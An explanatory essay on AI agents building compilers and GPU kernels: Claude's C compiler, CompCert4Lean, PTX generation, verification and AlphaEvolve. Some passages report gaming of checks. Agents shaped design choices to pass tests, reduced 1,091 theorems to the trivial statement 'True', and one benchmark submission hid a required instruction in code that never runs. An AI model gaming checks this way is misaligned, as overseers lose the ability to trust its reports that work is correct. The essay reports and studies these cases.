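Each agent ran in its own container, an isolated environment on the computer, and repeated the same cycle:

1. A script starts Claude with a fixed prompt, which tells it to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its progress, work out what to do next, and continue until the compiler is perfect.
2. The agent copies the project from a shared repository. It remembers nothing from earlier sessions, so it reads the notes and progress files that previous agents left there.
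3. It claims a task by adding a small text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a folder of current tasks. If two agents claim the same task, the version-control program git makes the second one choose another.
4. It does the work, merges in the other agents' changes, sends the result to the shared repository and removes its claim.
5. When the session ends, the script starts a new one. The loop has no end, although one agent stopped its own by accident when it killed every running shell, including the one that ran the script.

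No agent coordinated the others, and they could communicate only through files. They usually picked what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. He gave some of them standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code, speeding up the compiler, speeding up the code it produced, criticising the design or writing documentation.

The tests came from existing suites for C compilers and from open-source programs, for which Carlini wrote build scripts. He also adapted the tests to the weaknesses of a language model. A test run prints only a few lines and puts the rest in a log file, because long output crowds out other information the model needs. Claude also can't tell how much time has passed and would run tests for hours, so the harness has a fast mode that runs a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always gets the same sample, so it can check whether its last change broke anything. The samples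 differ between agents so that together they still cover all the tests.

This is the third degree on the four-degree scale, because automatic checks written by a person approved the code. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a commenter who objected that Carlini had to keep redesigning the tests and work out how to proceed when all sixteen agents got stuck on the same bug.

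### Why Linux stopped all sixteen agents

At first the work was easy to divide, because the test suite contained hundreds of independent tests and each agent could take a different failing one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on getting a different open-source program to compile, such as the database SQLite.

Linux could not be divided this way because building it is one task with one outcome. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the other agents' fixes. *Parallel subagents*, a UT Austin slide deck that discusses the case, treats two tasks as independent only if neither changes a file that the other reads or changes. Even then, two agents can interfere with each other if both depend on a design that is still changing.

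Carlini solved the problem by using GCC as an oracle, a reference whose output he could assume to be correct. A compiler translates C files one at a time, and a build can combine the output of two compilers if both follow the same conventions. His new test compiled a random majority of the Linux files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting system worked, the bug wasn't in Claude's share of the files. If it crashed, the agent switched some of those files to GCC and tried again.

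Suppose Linux had only twelve files, and Claude's compiler translated files 3 and 10 wrongly. Two agents draw different files at random and halve the suspect group after each crash:

| Build | Agent A: files compiled by CCC | Result | Agent B: files compiled by CCC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 7, 11 | crashes | 1, 5, 8, 10 | crashes |
| 2 | 2, 3 | crashes | 1, 5 | boots |
| 3 | 2 | boots | 8 | boots |
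| 4 | 3 | crashes | 10 | crashes |

Agent A now works on the bug in file 3 while agent B works on the one in file 10. If both had compiled all twelve files with CCC, they would have seen only whichever bug crashed the system first. The method also works well with many more files. A standard x86 configuration of Linux has 2,844 C files, according to the independent test *CCC vs GCC* (2026), and twelve halvings are enough to find one bad file among them.

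Halving fails when two files work separately but not together. This can happen if CCC makes each of them larger than GCC does and only their combined size exceeds some limit. Say files 4 and 9 are such a pair. A build with files 1 to 6 from CCC boots, and so does one with files 7 to 12, but a build with all twelve crashes. The agent then has to start from all twelve and switch a few files at a time back to GCC. With files 1 to 3 switched back, the system still crashes, so they are irrelevant. With files 4 to 6 switched back, it boots, so at least one of those matters. Repeating this narrows the set to files 4 and 9. Carlini needed this technique, called delta debugging, after the single-file bugs were gone. Testing every pair would have been impractical, since 2,844 files make about four million pairs.

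### What was missing or broken

The project still relied on GCC for some steps. On x86 processors, Linux starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for this mode must fit into 32 KB. Claude's compiler could produce correct code for it, but the result was over 60 KB, so the agents made it call GCC instead. ARM and RISC-V processors don't need this step. The agents had also started writing an assembler, which turns assembly code into machine code, and a linker, which joins the translated files into one program. Both were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's versions for his demonstration video.

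The claim about Linux also needs qualification. In *CCC vs GCC*, the compiler translated all 2,844 files without an error, with GCC handling the 16-bit code and the files already written in assembly. But linking then failed with 40,784 errors because CCC had incorrectly written some of the tables the linker needs. Carlini did get a bootable system, so the difference may come from the configuration or the version of the compiler. There was also a simpler failure. Within hours of the release, a user found that the "hello world" example in the project's instructions did not compile on a fresh Fedora or Ubuntu system, because CCC looked for two standard header files in the wrong place.

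The compiled programs were also slow. Carlini writes that CCC's output, even with every optimisation switched on, is less efficient than GCC's with every optimisation switched off. Independent measurements vary much more than this suggests. In Gnanasekaran, *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, the test program ran slightly faster than with unoptimised GCC. The table shows running time relative to the same program compiled by GCC, without optimisation and at -O2, a common optimisation setting:

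| Program compiled by CCC | Relative to unoptimised GCC | Relative to GCC at -O2 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing machine simulator (Gnanasekaran) | about 0.9 | 2.76 |
| Small test with 32 variables (*CCC vs GCC*) | 4.2 | 41.6 |
| 42 SQLite operations (*CCC vs GCC*) | 737 | 1,242 |

CCC's main weakness is its use of registers. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* (2026) compares the two compilers on a function that adds two integers. With full optimisation, GCC compiles it to one addition and a return. CCC's code copies both numbers from registers to memory, then loads them back before adding them. CCC also keeps code that can never run. *CCC vs GCC* found that CCC's output for SQLite was identical byte for byte whether or not the user had asked for optimisation.

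Most of the 737-fold slowdown comes from one query, which took 7,432 seconds of the two hours and six minutes. Without it, the slowdown would be around 15 times. *CCC vs GCC* attributes the query's slowness to the many wasted memory moves, multiplied over a loop of a billion steps. But the number of steps doesn't explain the factor, because if each step takes four times as long, the whole loop also takes four times as long. The GCC version finished this query in 0.047 seconds, which is too short for a billion steps on any processor, so it must have used a shorter method. The CCC version probably did not, which would point to a hidden bug in the compiler that makes SQLite use a much slower method to get the same answer.

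Near the end of the project, as the code grew, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added a system that tested every change before it could enter the shared code. He then tried hard to remove several of the compiler's limitations, but new features and fixes kept breaking features that already worked. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6.

### Did the agents build a compiler or just pass the tests?

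Chris Lattner, who founded the widely used compiler project LLVM, read the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) calls the compiler a competent textbook implementation, like one a strong team of undergraduates might build before years of refinement. The first major commit already contained the basic architecture, and he was more impressed that the parts fit together than by any single function. He found nothing novel in the design, and many of the parts come straight from existing practice. For instance, the intermediate representation has an instruction called GetElementPtr, as LLVM's does.

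His main criticism is that the agents made several design choices to pass tests, where a person would have looked for a general solution. He therefore expected the compiler to do badly on programs outside its test suite, and thought its reported bugs confirmed this.

John Regehr tested something very close to that prediction. His research group makes Csmith and YARPGen, which test compilers by generating random valid C programs. A user had already tried both on CCC, which compiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs wrongly without any error message. Regehr (2026) then ran YARPGen in a loop. Whenever CCC mistranslated a program, he used another tool to shrink the program to a few lines and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix the compiler. After 11 fixes, he found no more mistakes in about 200,000 YARPGen tests run in one night, or in about 200,000 tests with Csmith,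 which he had not used for the repairs.

Most of the 11 bugs were elementary. For example, an unsigned 32-bit number in C cannot be negative, so −8 has to wrap around to 4,294,967,288, but CCC could leave it as −8 in some constant expressions. Regehr says someone who hadn't read the C standard carefully would make such mistakes, and he doesn't think his group ever found one like this in GCC.

These results count against the stronger version of Lattner's criticism. If the agents had built the whole design around their tests, a few local repairs would not have fixed it for so many new programs. Regehr says this outcome was far from certain in advance. He still does not consider CCC even a useful prototype by the standards of people who work on production compilers. The generators also cover only part of C, and bugs remained after the clean nights. By late March, Regehr (2026), in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom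 LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, put the number of easy-to-find mistranslation bugs at 34.

Regehr thinks the agents would have avoided these bugs if Carlini had included the two generators in the harness. CCC had passed 99% of GCC's "torture" tests, but a fixed set of tests is a weaker check than a program that keeps generating new ones. Carlini had also told one agent to make the compiled code efficient, but Regehr suspects that the agent needed a number to improve, such as the count of instructions that a compiled program executes, with unoptimised GCC as the baseline. He calls this speculation.

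CCC also missed errors that GCC caught. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* tested both compilers on six broken programs. GCC flagged all six, while CCC silently accepted four, including one that stored the text "hello" in an integer variable. Tests that only run valid programs can't detect this failure. CCC was thus good at what the harness measured and unreliable elsewhere, which is roughly Lattner's point, but better measurements could fix a good part of the problem.

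### The training-data objection

Many critics were unimpressed because the model had seen compilers before. Textbooks and public repositories are full of them, and GCC and LLVM are both open source. One reaction InfoQ collected was that Anthropic had spent $20,000 to get back code from its own training data. Lattner also thinks Claude effectively translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust, and he reports that other people found standard headers and utility code that closely resembled existing files. So "clean-room" here can only mean that the agents could not look anything up while they worked.

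Lattner nonetheless finds the criticism ridiculous, because he learned from GCC himself when he built Clang, LLVM's C compiler. That is a fair answer to a charge of cheating, but it leaves open how far the result generalizes to other tasks.

The earlier Claude models offer a better test. Carlini had set the same project for every model in the Claude 4 series. Opus models before 4.5 could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. GCC and LLVM were public long before any of these models existed, so access to their code can't explain why only Opus 4.6 got as far as Linux. Something else improved, probably the ability to keep a large program consistent over many sessions. (Carlini doesn't say how much the harness changed between attempts, and a better one would account for part of the gain.)

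The objection is stronger for tests. C has a written standard, test suites collected over decades, and thousands of programs whose correct behaviour is known. The agents could also use GCC to compile any Linux file correctly, and without it all sixteen would have stayed stuck on the same bug. The popular comparison between the agents' two weeks and GCC's 37 years leaves out GCC's help. It is also misleading because, as Microsoft's Steve Sinofsky pointed out, GCC already worked for the C of its day in 1987, and its developers spent the later decades adding new language features, support for new processors and optimisations.

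### Later attempts

Xiaomi gave its model MiMo-V2.5-Pro a smaller version of the task, taken from a compiler course at Peking University. The model had to write a compiler in Rust that translates SysY, a simple teaching language based on C, into RISC-V assembly code. Xiaomi says the model finished in 4.3 hours and passed all 233 of the course's hidden tests, and that a student typically needs several weeks. The assignment's requirements are even clearer than those for a C compiler.

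The most ambitious later project, *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), used AI agents to translate the core of CompCert from Rocq to Lean. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its assembly code behaves as the C program should. Rocq and Lean are both languages for programs and proofs, and AI systems now use Lean for much of their mathematical work. One expert directed the agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and later on GPT-6 Astra. The translation took about six weeks, 12,435 recorded sessions and 83.5 billion tokens, around 39 times as many as CCC took.

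Of the expert's 1,071 messages, 951 organised the work, 117 reviewed or discussed it, and only three contained a technical suggestion, one of which an agent had to correct. Most of the tokens went into checking. When the agents first translated the theorems that the compiler has to satisfy, they reduced 1,091 of them to the statement "True", which is trivial to prove. The code still built without errors, and only a comparison with the original exposed the problem.

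Wang and colleagues also used the original CompCert as an oracle, but more precisely than Carlini had used GCC. They compared the two compilers' internal forms of each program after each of nine stages, and these were identical for all 18,807 programs compared at the -O2 setting. With this method, a mistake would show up at the stage that caused it, even if the finished program still gave the right answer.

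CompCert4Lean also produces much faster code than CCC. On 29 small programs, its code takes about 26% longer to run than GCC's optimised code, nearly the same slowdown as with the original CompCert. But it takes about twice as long as the original to compile a program.

Wang and colleagues then gave Astra 24 hours to make the compiled programs faster. It had benchmarks to measure its progress, and the proof still had to hold. This is close to the experiment Regehr had proposed. Without human input, Astra added three optimisation passes, including one that unrolls loops and one that reorders instructions. The 29 programs then ran in 11.7% less time than with the original CompCert, which removes more than half of the gap to GCC if the two sets of timings are comparable. Running time on ten inputs from SPEC, a standard benchmark suite, fell by 6.9%. Astra had tuned its changes on the same programs,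 so the gain on others could be smaller. Given the same time on the Rocq version, Astra added no new passes and cut running time by only 2.3% on the 29 programs and 2.2% on SPEC, but one run in each language is too few to explain the difference.

### Rebuilding a compiler and designing one

All of these projects started from a language that someone had already defined, and most also started from a design that had already worked. Loop unrolling and instruction reordering are old ideas too, although Astra had to choose them, fit them into CompCert's structure and prove them correct. Lattner argues that agents do well when a test can measure success, and that a new abstraction has no test because nobody can yet say what it should do.

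AI can still do more than copy. Regehr describes a case from LLVM, whose optimiser tries to work out in advance which bits of a number are certain to be 0 or 1. For each operation, such as addition, it needs a function that takes what is known about the inputs and returns what is known about the result. Codex wrote decent functions by itself. When Regehr gave it one tool that checked whether a function ever returned false information, and another that measured how much information it returned, Codex produced better functions than any he had seen in LLVM or in his own group's research. Each tool catches functions that do well only on the other's test. For example, a function that returns no information is never wrong but scores zero on the second test.

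Regehr knows of no comparable test for the architecture of a whole program. His example is JustHTML, a parser for web pages that a coding agent wrote against a large existing test suite. The agent ended up with a structure it could not develop further, and the human author had to lead it through a redesign. CCC's late regressions look similar, though nobody has shown that its architecture caused them.

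A compiler for a new AI chip lies between these cases. Its input could be ordinary PyTorch or Triton code, so an older chip can supply the expected results, apart from rounding differences, much as GCC did for Linux. Engineers can also measure speed as soon as they have the chip or a good simulator. Agents could therefore do much of the implementation and tuning. It is harder to test whether the intermediate representation suits the chip's memory and arithmetic units, because a poor choice may show up only months later, when the optimisations the chip needs prove hard to add.

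## Assembly code from a model instead of a compiler

AI agents wrote CCC and CompCert4Lean, compilers that run without any language model. AI can also tune an existing compiler for a particular program, or write the assembly code itself in place of the compiler.

NVIDIA's CompileIQ autotunes only the compiler's settings, which affect, for example, how the compiler assigns registers and orders instructions. The kernel's source code stays the same. NVIDIA reports that Meta gained up to 15% on Triton kernels. For highly optimised workloads, NVIDIA's *CompileIQ Documentation* mentions improvements of 2% to 3% in some cases. The compiler still does the translation, so a bad search wastes time but should not produce wrong results, unless an unusual setting exposes a bug. However, CompileIQ can't find an optimisation that the compiler can't perform. Finding one requires searching through the instructions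 themselves.

### Searching through instructions

Superoptimisation is the search for the fastest sequence of instructions that does the same thing as a given program. Massalin's 1987 superoptimiser tried every sequence in order of length and kept the first that matched the original on a set of tests. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) reports that it could handle sequences of up to 12 instructions, but only with 10 to 15 kinds of instruction to choose from. A 64-bit x86 processor has nearly 400, so an 11-instruction program has about 400¹¹, or 4 × 10²⁸, possible versions, not counting the choice of registers.

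Schkufza and colleagues' own system, STOKE, therefore searches at random. It keeps changing the current program and gives each version a cost:

cost = (wrong bits in the output on test inputs) + (estimated running time)

STOKE always accepts a change that lowers the cost. It accepts one that raises the cost by d with probability e^(−βd), where β is a constant, so that the search can get out of dead ends. If β is 0.1, for example, a change that adds 10 to the cost has a 37% chance of being accepted. A separate program then tries to prove that the most promising versions are equivalent to the original. It can run fewer than 100 of these checks per second, which is too slow to check every step.

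In one case, STOKE reduced a multiplication routine from the OpenSSL cryptography library to 11 instructions. Its version was 1.6 times as fast as GCC's optimised version and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten one. GCC used four 64-bit multiplications, although the processor can compute the whole product with a single instruction. Schkufza and colleagues note that no series of small improvements leads from GCC's version to STOKE's. But STOKE can only handle code without loops.

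Google DeepMind (2023) announced AlphaDev, which learned how to search for assembly programs. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) turned writing assembly code into a single-player game in which each move adds an instruction, and trained a network to play it. They targeted routines that sort only a few numbers, because longer sorts use these routines constantly.

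In such a short routine, removing even one instruction can matter. Suppose registers P, Q and R hold the numbers A, B and C, and an earlier step has made sure that B ≤ C. This simplified code finishes the sort:

```
1  S = R                    S is C
2  if P < S then S = P      S is the smaller of A and C
3  if P > R then R = P      R is the largest number
4  P = S                    P is the smaller of A and C
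5  if S >= Q then P = Q     P is the smallest number
6  if S >= Q then Q = S     Q is the middle number
```

Instruction 4 is unnecessary. Without it, P still holds A when instruction 5 runs. If S is at least B, instruction 5 replaces P with B anyway. If S is less than B, then S cannot be C, because B ≤ C, so S is A, which P already holds. AlphaDev found a saving of this kind for three numbers. It works only because the earlier step ensures that B ≤ C. With A = 7, B = 5 and C = 3, the shorter code would give 7 as the smallest number.

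LLVM's C++ library adopted AlphaDev's routines. *AI Builds Better Sorting Algorithms* reports that the time for sorting five numbers fell from 6.79 to 1.98 nanoseconds, while for 262,144 numbers it fell only from 61.4 to 60.8, or 1%. (These must be times per number, since no processor sorts 262,144 numbers in 61 nanoseconds.) Long sorts gain little because they spend little of their time in these short routines. The more than threefold speed-up for five numbers probably came mostly from replacing branches with conditional moves like those above, since deleting a few instructions can't explain a gain that large.

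Language models can work on longer programs, including ones with loops. In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) collected 8,072 competition programs, averaging 130 lines of assembly code after GCC had optimised them. Claude Opus 4, the strongest of 23 existing models, rewrote 51.5% of the test programs correctly, with an average speed-up of 1.43 times, counting failures as no speed-up. Reinforcement learning then raised a small 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 61.4% to 95.0% and its average speed-up from 1.10 to 1.46 times.

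But Wei and colleagues accepted any program that passed the tests, without the proof that STOKE required. The tests covered 87.3% of the branches, so a mistake in the other branches could go unnoticed.

### From Triton to PTX without the Triton compiler

STOKE and SuperCoder improve code that a compiler has produced. *AI as a Compiler* (Costa, Castes et al., 2026) instead had GPT-6 Astra translate Triton kernels directly into PTX. A Triton kernel describes what to calculate for each tile of data. The Triton compiler normally chooses the instructions, divides the data among threads, and works out when threads must wait for one another, but here Astra had to do this. NVIDIA's PTXAS still turned the PTX into machine code, so the experiment did not produce the AI-written binaries that Elon Musk and others have forecast.

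Each task fixed the array sizes, the number of threads and the chip. The procedure was:

1. Astra reads the Triton kernel and writes a first version in PTX. It can look up NVIDIA's documentation.
2. A program assembles the code, looks for memory errors, and compares the output with Triton's on random inputs, including some that provoke overflow or rounding errors. It also times the code.
3. Astra uses the profiler's measurements to find what limits the speed, and plans a change. This can be as small as one instruction or as large as a new division of work among the threads.
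4. Several copies of the model carry out the plan independently. Only versions that pass every check and run faster can serve as the next starting point.
5. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

Costa and colleagues chose a demanding baseline. They rewrote slow Triton kernels and autotuned every kernel for each chip. The results for most of their twelve common kernels, with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers on L40S, H100 and B200 chips, were:

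| Operation | Speed relative to tuned Triton |
|---|---|
| Four element-wise operations, such as ReLU | within about 1% |
| Matrix times vector | 0.98 to 1.15 |
| Softmax | 1.08 to 1.29 |
| Matrix multiplication, 16-bit | 0.83 on H100, about 1.00 on the others |
| Matrix multiplication, 8-bit | 1.61 on H100, 1.15 on L40S, about 1.00 on B200 |
| Convolution | 1.17 to 2.23 |

(Their appendix gives 3.17 for one convolution on the L40S, which contradicts the range in their main results.)

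They also tried ten kernels from recent research papers on the B200. Two versions of BitDelta ran 3.34 and 2.51 times as fast as Triton's code, and three kinds of attention or similar operations ran 1.37 to 1.55 times as fast. The other five ran 0.97 to 1.10 times as fast. Element-wise operations gained nothing because memory already limits their speed.

BitDelta stores each weight as a single bit, where 0 means −1 and 1 means +1. Triton's code calculates 2b − 1 for each bit b, converts the result to a 16-bit number, and puts it in shared memory for the tensor cores. In floating-point format, +1 and −1 differ only in their sign bit, so Astra's code sets the sign bits of two weights with one instruction and writes the weights straight into the memory that the tensor cores read. A general compiler is unlikely to contain a rule for this shortcut.

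The 1.37 for FlashAttention is a speedup over Triton, which is not the fastest way to compute attention on this chip. Zadouri and colleagues' handwritten FlashAttention-4 was up to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton version. The two comparisons may differ in their Triton code and input sizes, but Astra's kernel was probably still much slower than FlashAttention-4.

The element-wise kernels generally cost less than $1.50 each in model fees, and the convolutions and matrix multiplications cost about $5 to $12 each. Astra eventually produced an accepted version of every kernel in both sets. Costa and colleagues do not report what share of attempts were correct.

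Astra may have seen many of these kernels in training. Costa and colleagues therefore generated random kernels of about 150 lines that implement no known algorithm, and Astra translated all of them correctly. It also followed the code when the names and comments were misleading, as in a kernel called ReLU whose comments specified a different operation. These tests checked only correctness, so knowledge of published kernels may still have helped Astra write fast code.

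This ability is new. On 16-bit matrix multiplication, with the same budget for each model, GPT-5.4's code reached 0.73 times Triton's speed, GPT-5.5's reached 0.87, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reached 0.97. Astra was the first model whose code matched Triton's speed.

### PTX against NVIDIA's own libraries

*PTXBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured correctness rates and used a stronger baseline, mainly cuBLAS and cuDNN. The models wrote CUDA code containing PTX for matrix multiplication and four forms of attention, on the H100 and the newer B200. A model had eight turns per run and saw the errors and timings from earlier turns. Twelve runs gave 96 attempts at each task.

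The prompt included 20,000 to 30,000 tokens about the chip and its special instructions. When Gemini 3.1 Pro got only the chip's basic parameters, 26% of its attempts at one task were correct, but none used the special instructions. The benchmark counts an attempt only if the chip executes one of these instructions. This check was necessary because one submission had put the required instruction in a function, `dummy_target_kernel`, that never ran.

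The table shows the best result from any of the five models. "Backward" attention calculates the gradients for training, and in "causal" attention each word relates only to itself and earlier words.

| Operation | H100: correct attempts | H100: best speed relative to library | B200: correct attempts | B200: best speed relative to library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 95% | 0.98 | 80% | 1.01 |
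| Attention, forward | 91% | 0.87 | 40% | 0.54 |
| Attention, forward, causal | 75% | 0.87 | 43% | 0.45 |
| Attention, backward | 79% | 0.70 | 38% | 0.37 |
| Attention, backward, causal | 52% | 0.75 | 31% | 0.34 |

The best kernels match NVIDIA's library on matrix multiplication but are slower on attention, especially on the newer chip. On the H100, the full coding agents Codex and Google's Antigravity used 3.3 to 5.8 times as many tokens as the simple eight-turn loop and still produced slower attention kernels.

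Zhang, Dong and colleagues also had some of the models write the same kernels in Triton, which is the most direct test of whether skipping the compiler helps. On the B200, GPT-5.6 Sol's best Triton kernel was faster than its best PTX kernel on all five tasks. For backward attention, the Triton kernel ran at 0.63 times the speed of cuDNN and the PTX kernel at 0.37 times. On the H100, PTX was slightly faster for both kinds of causal attention.

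The Triton compiler clearly helped the models of mid-2026 on the newest chip. Costa and colleagues got better results with PTX, but they used a stronger model, gave it a finished Triton kernel to start from, and let it spend up to $15. It is unclear which of these differences mattered most.

Part of the difficulty is a shortage of training data, which developers can reduce. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open model, wrote no correct H100 kernel for any of the five tasks. Zhang, Dong and colleagues trained it on 158 examples of Gemini repairing one of Qwen's failed kernels. It then solved each task in 3% to 20% of attempts, but its Triton code became less reliable.

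### How to check code that nobody reads

People trust a compiler's output, though they rarely read it, because the same compiler has already translated a huge number of programs. A model's PTX has no such track record, so every kernel needs its own check.

Testing works for any kernel but can miss data races, the occasional errors that arise when threads access the same memory location in the wrong order. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, found races in three of the seven kernels in a well-known NVIDIA tutorial. Those three relied on threads keeping in step, which NVIDIA later stopped guaranteeing. Zhang, Dong and colleagues did not use NVIDIA's tool for detecting races because it often makes a kernel run over 1,000 times slower and still misses some races.

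Driscoll and colleagues found the races with Volta, a program that performs translation validation. This means proving, for each translation separately, that the output behaves like the input. Volta runs both kernels on symbols instead of numbers and compares the resulting formulas. Take softmax with two inputs, x and y. A simple kernel calculates the first output as

eˣ / (eˣ + eʸ)

FlashAttention first subtracts the larger input, M, from both:

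eˣ⁻ᴹ / (eˣ⁻ᴹ + eʸ⁻ᴹ)

The factor e⁻ᴹ cancels, so the formulas are equal for every x and y. But the all-zero softmax that passed *KernelBench* would fail, because zero does not equal this formula.

Threads can run in an enormous number of orders, but Volta tries only one and records every read and write. Driscoll and colleagues proved that if this order reveals no race or deadlock, every other order gives the same formula. Each check took less than three minutes, even for FlashAttention-2 and an AI-written convolution that ran 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's.

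The method works only if the array sizes are fixed and the data does not affect which branch the code takes. Volta checks one block of threads, on the assumption that the others behave the same way. It also treats numbers as exact, so it counts the simple softmax and FlashAttention's version as equal. In 32-bit arithmetic, if x and y are both 100, the simple softmax overflows while FlashAttention's version correctly gives 0.5, so a proved kernel still needs numerical tests.

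The most serious limit for fast kernels is that Volta did not support the asynchronous instructions of Hopper and Blackwell. Costa and colleagues measured what this costs by accepting only kernels that Volta could prove correct. The table gives speeds relative to Triton on a B200 with 16-bit numbers:

| Kernel | Tests only | Tests and proof |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Matrix times vector | 1.15 | 1.15 |
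| Matrix multiplication | 1.03 | 0.24 |
| FlashAttention | 1.37 | 0.78 |
| Convolution | 1.35 | 0.77 |

They then added many of the missing instructions to Volta. The extended version could verify ten of the twelve common kernels and six of the ten recent ones as Astra had written them, with no loss of speed. But the code that users have to trust grew from 42,000 to 60,000 lines, and Costa and colleagues do not claim that the extensions are sound, so the checker might approve a wrong kernel. BitDelta, which had the largest speed-up, was not among the verified kernels. Its sign-bit trick depends on how the chip stores numbers, which Volta does not account for.

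CompCert's proof is about the compiler itself, so it covers every program the compiler will ever translate. Nobody knows how to prove something similar about a language model. CompCert also produces code only for ordinary processors, not GPUs. However, its register allocator has no proof. Instead, a small proved checker accepts or rejects each allocation. A language model could be used the same way if someone built a proved checker for modern GPU instructions. Tests are the only check that works for all GPU code. Translation validation works for some kernels at fixed sizes, and there is no counterpart to CompCert for GPU kernels like these.

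### When it makes sense to skip the compiler

The main argument for skipping the compiler is that its rules have to suit all programs, while a model can fit the code to one kernel, one input size and one chip. Costa and colleagues' results support this for BitDelta, convolution and attention. But some of Astra's improvements are more general. For 8-bit matrix multiplication on the H100, Astra used instructions that each cover four times as much of the output as Triton's. If the Triton developers changed their compiler to do the same, all its users would benefit, without having to pay for a model or check the code it writes.

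Costa and colleagues also see promise in this approach for new chips that have no good compiler yet. This is plausible because a model could save years of compiler development, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. The models tested in *PTXBench* did much worse on attention for the B200 than for the older H100, even though their prompts explained both chips' special instructions. Zhang, Dong and colleagues found the existing documentation of such instructions uneven and sometimes wrong, and a new company's chip would probably have even less documentation.

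One objection is that a model gives different code each time. Costa and colleagues ran four of their B200 tasks five times each. The speed-up ranged from 1.71 to 2.23 for 8-bit convolution, averaging 2.00, and from 1.08 to 1.37 for FlashAttention, averaging 1.24. The 2.23 and 1.37 in their main results are therefore the best of five runs. A team can save the best version and keep using it, but when someone changes the kernel, the next version may be slower.

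PTX code is also long, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake. The FlashAttention-2 kernel that Driscoll and colleagues checked has 2,048 lines of it. That length may be one reason GPT-5.6 Sol did better with Triton on the B200, although it has probably also seen more Triton code.

The loss of portability and readability matters less if the team keeps the Triton source. People can still read what the kernel should do, and a model or the ordinary compiler can translate it again for the next chip. If AI wrote binaries without any source code, both problems would apply in full.

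The last objection is cost. The Triton compiler translates a kernel in milliseconds, and its development cost is spread over every program that uses it. Using a model costs money for each kernel, and usually again for each new size or chip. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the kernel runs. At the average speed-up of 1.24, Astra's FlashAttention kernel saves 19% of the time spent on attention. If a B200 costs $4 per hour, the $15 budget pays for itself after about 20 hours of attention. If attention takes a fifth of the total running time, that is about 100 GPU-hours, which a company with 1,000 chips uses in six minutes. For SwiGLU, one of the element-wise operations, the average speed-up over five runs was 1.000, so even a $1 budget would never pay for itself.

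## Faster training and serving code at Google, Meta and Anthropic

The more chips run an AI-written kernel, the sooner its savings exceed the cost of writing it, and Google, Meta and Anthropic run very many chips. All three have published results on how well AI speeds up the kinds of code they depend on. Google and Meta also report the effect on a whole training run or service, which kernel benchmarks rarely measure. The gains range from 1% to 52 times, and much of that spread comes from how slow the original code was.

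### How AlphaEvolve searches

In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, which combines its Gemini models with evolutionary search. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats a loop:

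1. It picks a parent program from a database of earlier versions, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background material the engineer has provided.
3. A Gemini model proposes changes. Each one consists of a passage to find in the code and a passage to put in its place.
4. The system applies the changes and scores the new program. It can start with small, easy tests, so that bad versions drop out early.
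5. It stores the new program and its scores in the database.

AlphaEvolve's database has to reuse good programs without losing variety. It draws on two older methods, one that evolves several populations separately and one that keeps the best program of each kind. The smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, generates many ideas quickly, and the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro adds better ones less often. AlphaEvolve needs only a few thousand proposals, while Google's earlier system FunSearch needed millions, so it can spend around 100 hours of computing on testing a single program.

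Novikov and colleagues used two mathematical problems to test whether the evolution was necessary. Results on both got worse when the model always started from the original program. They did not repeat this test on kernels.

Automatic scoring determines which versions the search keeps, so the search is at the third degree of taking over. But people chose what to improve and defined what counts as better.

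### A 23% faster kernel and 1% less training time

Google's most informative result concerns a matrix multiplication kernel that it uses to train Gemini on TPUs, its own AI chips. AlphaEvolve wrote a new heuristic, a short rule that chooses the tile size based on the shapes of the matrices, but did not rewrite the kernel itself.

Suppose a matrix has 1,100 columns and the kernel uses tiles 512 columns wide. It needs three tiles, which cover 1,536 columns, so 28% of its work is spent on padding. Three tiles of 384 columns cover 1,152 and waste less than 5%. But if the matrix has 1,024 columns, two tiles of 512 fit exactly, while three tiles of 384 waste 11%. Choosing a tile size in practice is harder because the best size also depends on the chip's memory, the operations before and after the multiplication, and details of the compiler.

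Autotuning can find a good tile size for each shape, but it has to run again whenever a researcher changes the shape. A good rule for choosing tile sizes works immediately for new shapes. Novikov and colleagues collected shapes that Google's kernel users needed, gave AlphaEvolve half of them to optimise on real TPUs, and kept the other half for testing. The rule can't make the result wrong because it affects only how the kernel divides the work.

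The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule Google's experts had designed, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. Google uses the rule in production. Novikov and colleagues write that the work took days instead of several months, but Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the earlier time as weeks.

Amdahl's law connects the two percentages. If the kernel took a share s of the training time and became 1.23 times as fast, the saving is

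s × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.187 × s

A saving of 0.01 then gives s = 0.053, so the kernel took about 5% of the training time. If "23% faster" means 23% less time, the share is 4.3%. Rounding matters more, since a true saving between 0.5% and 1.5% would give a share between 2.7% and 8%. The calculation also assumes that the average over shapes reflects how often Gemini uses each one.

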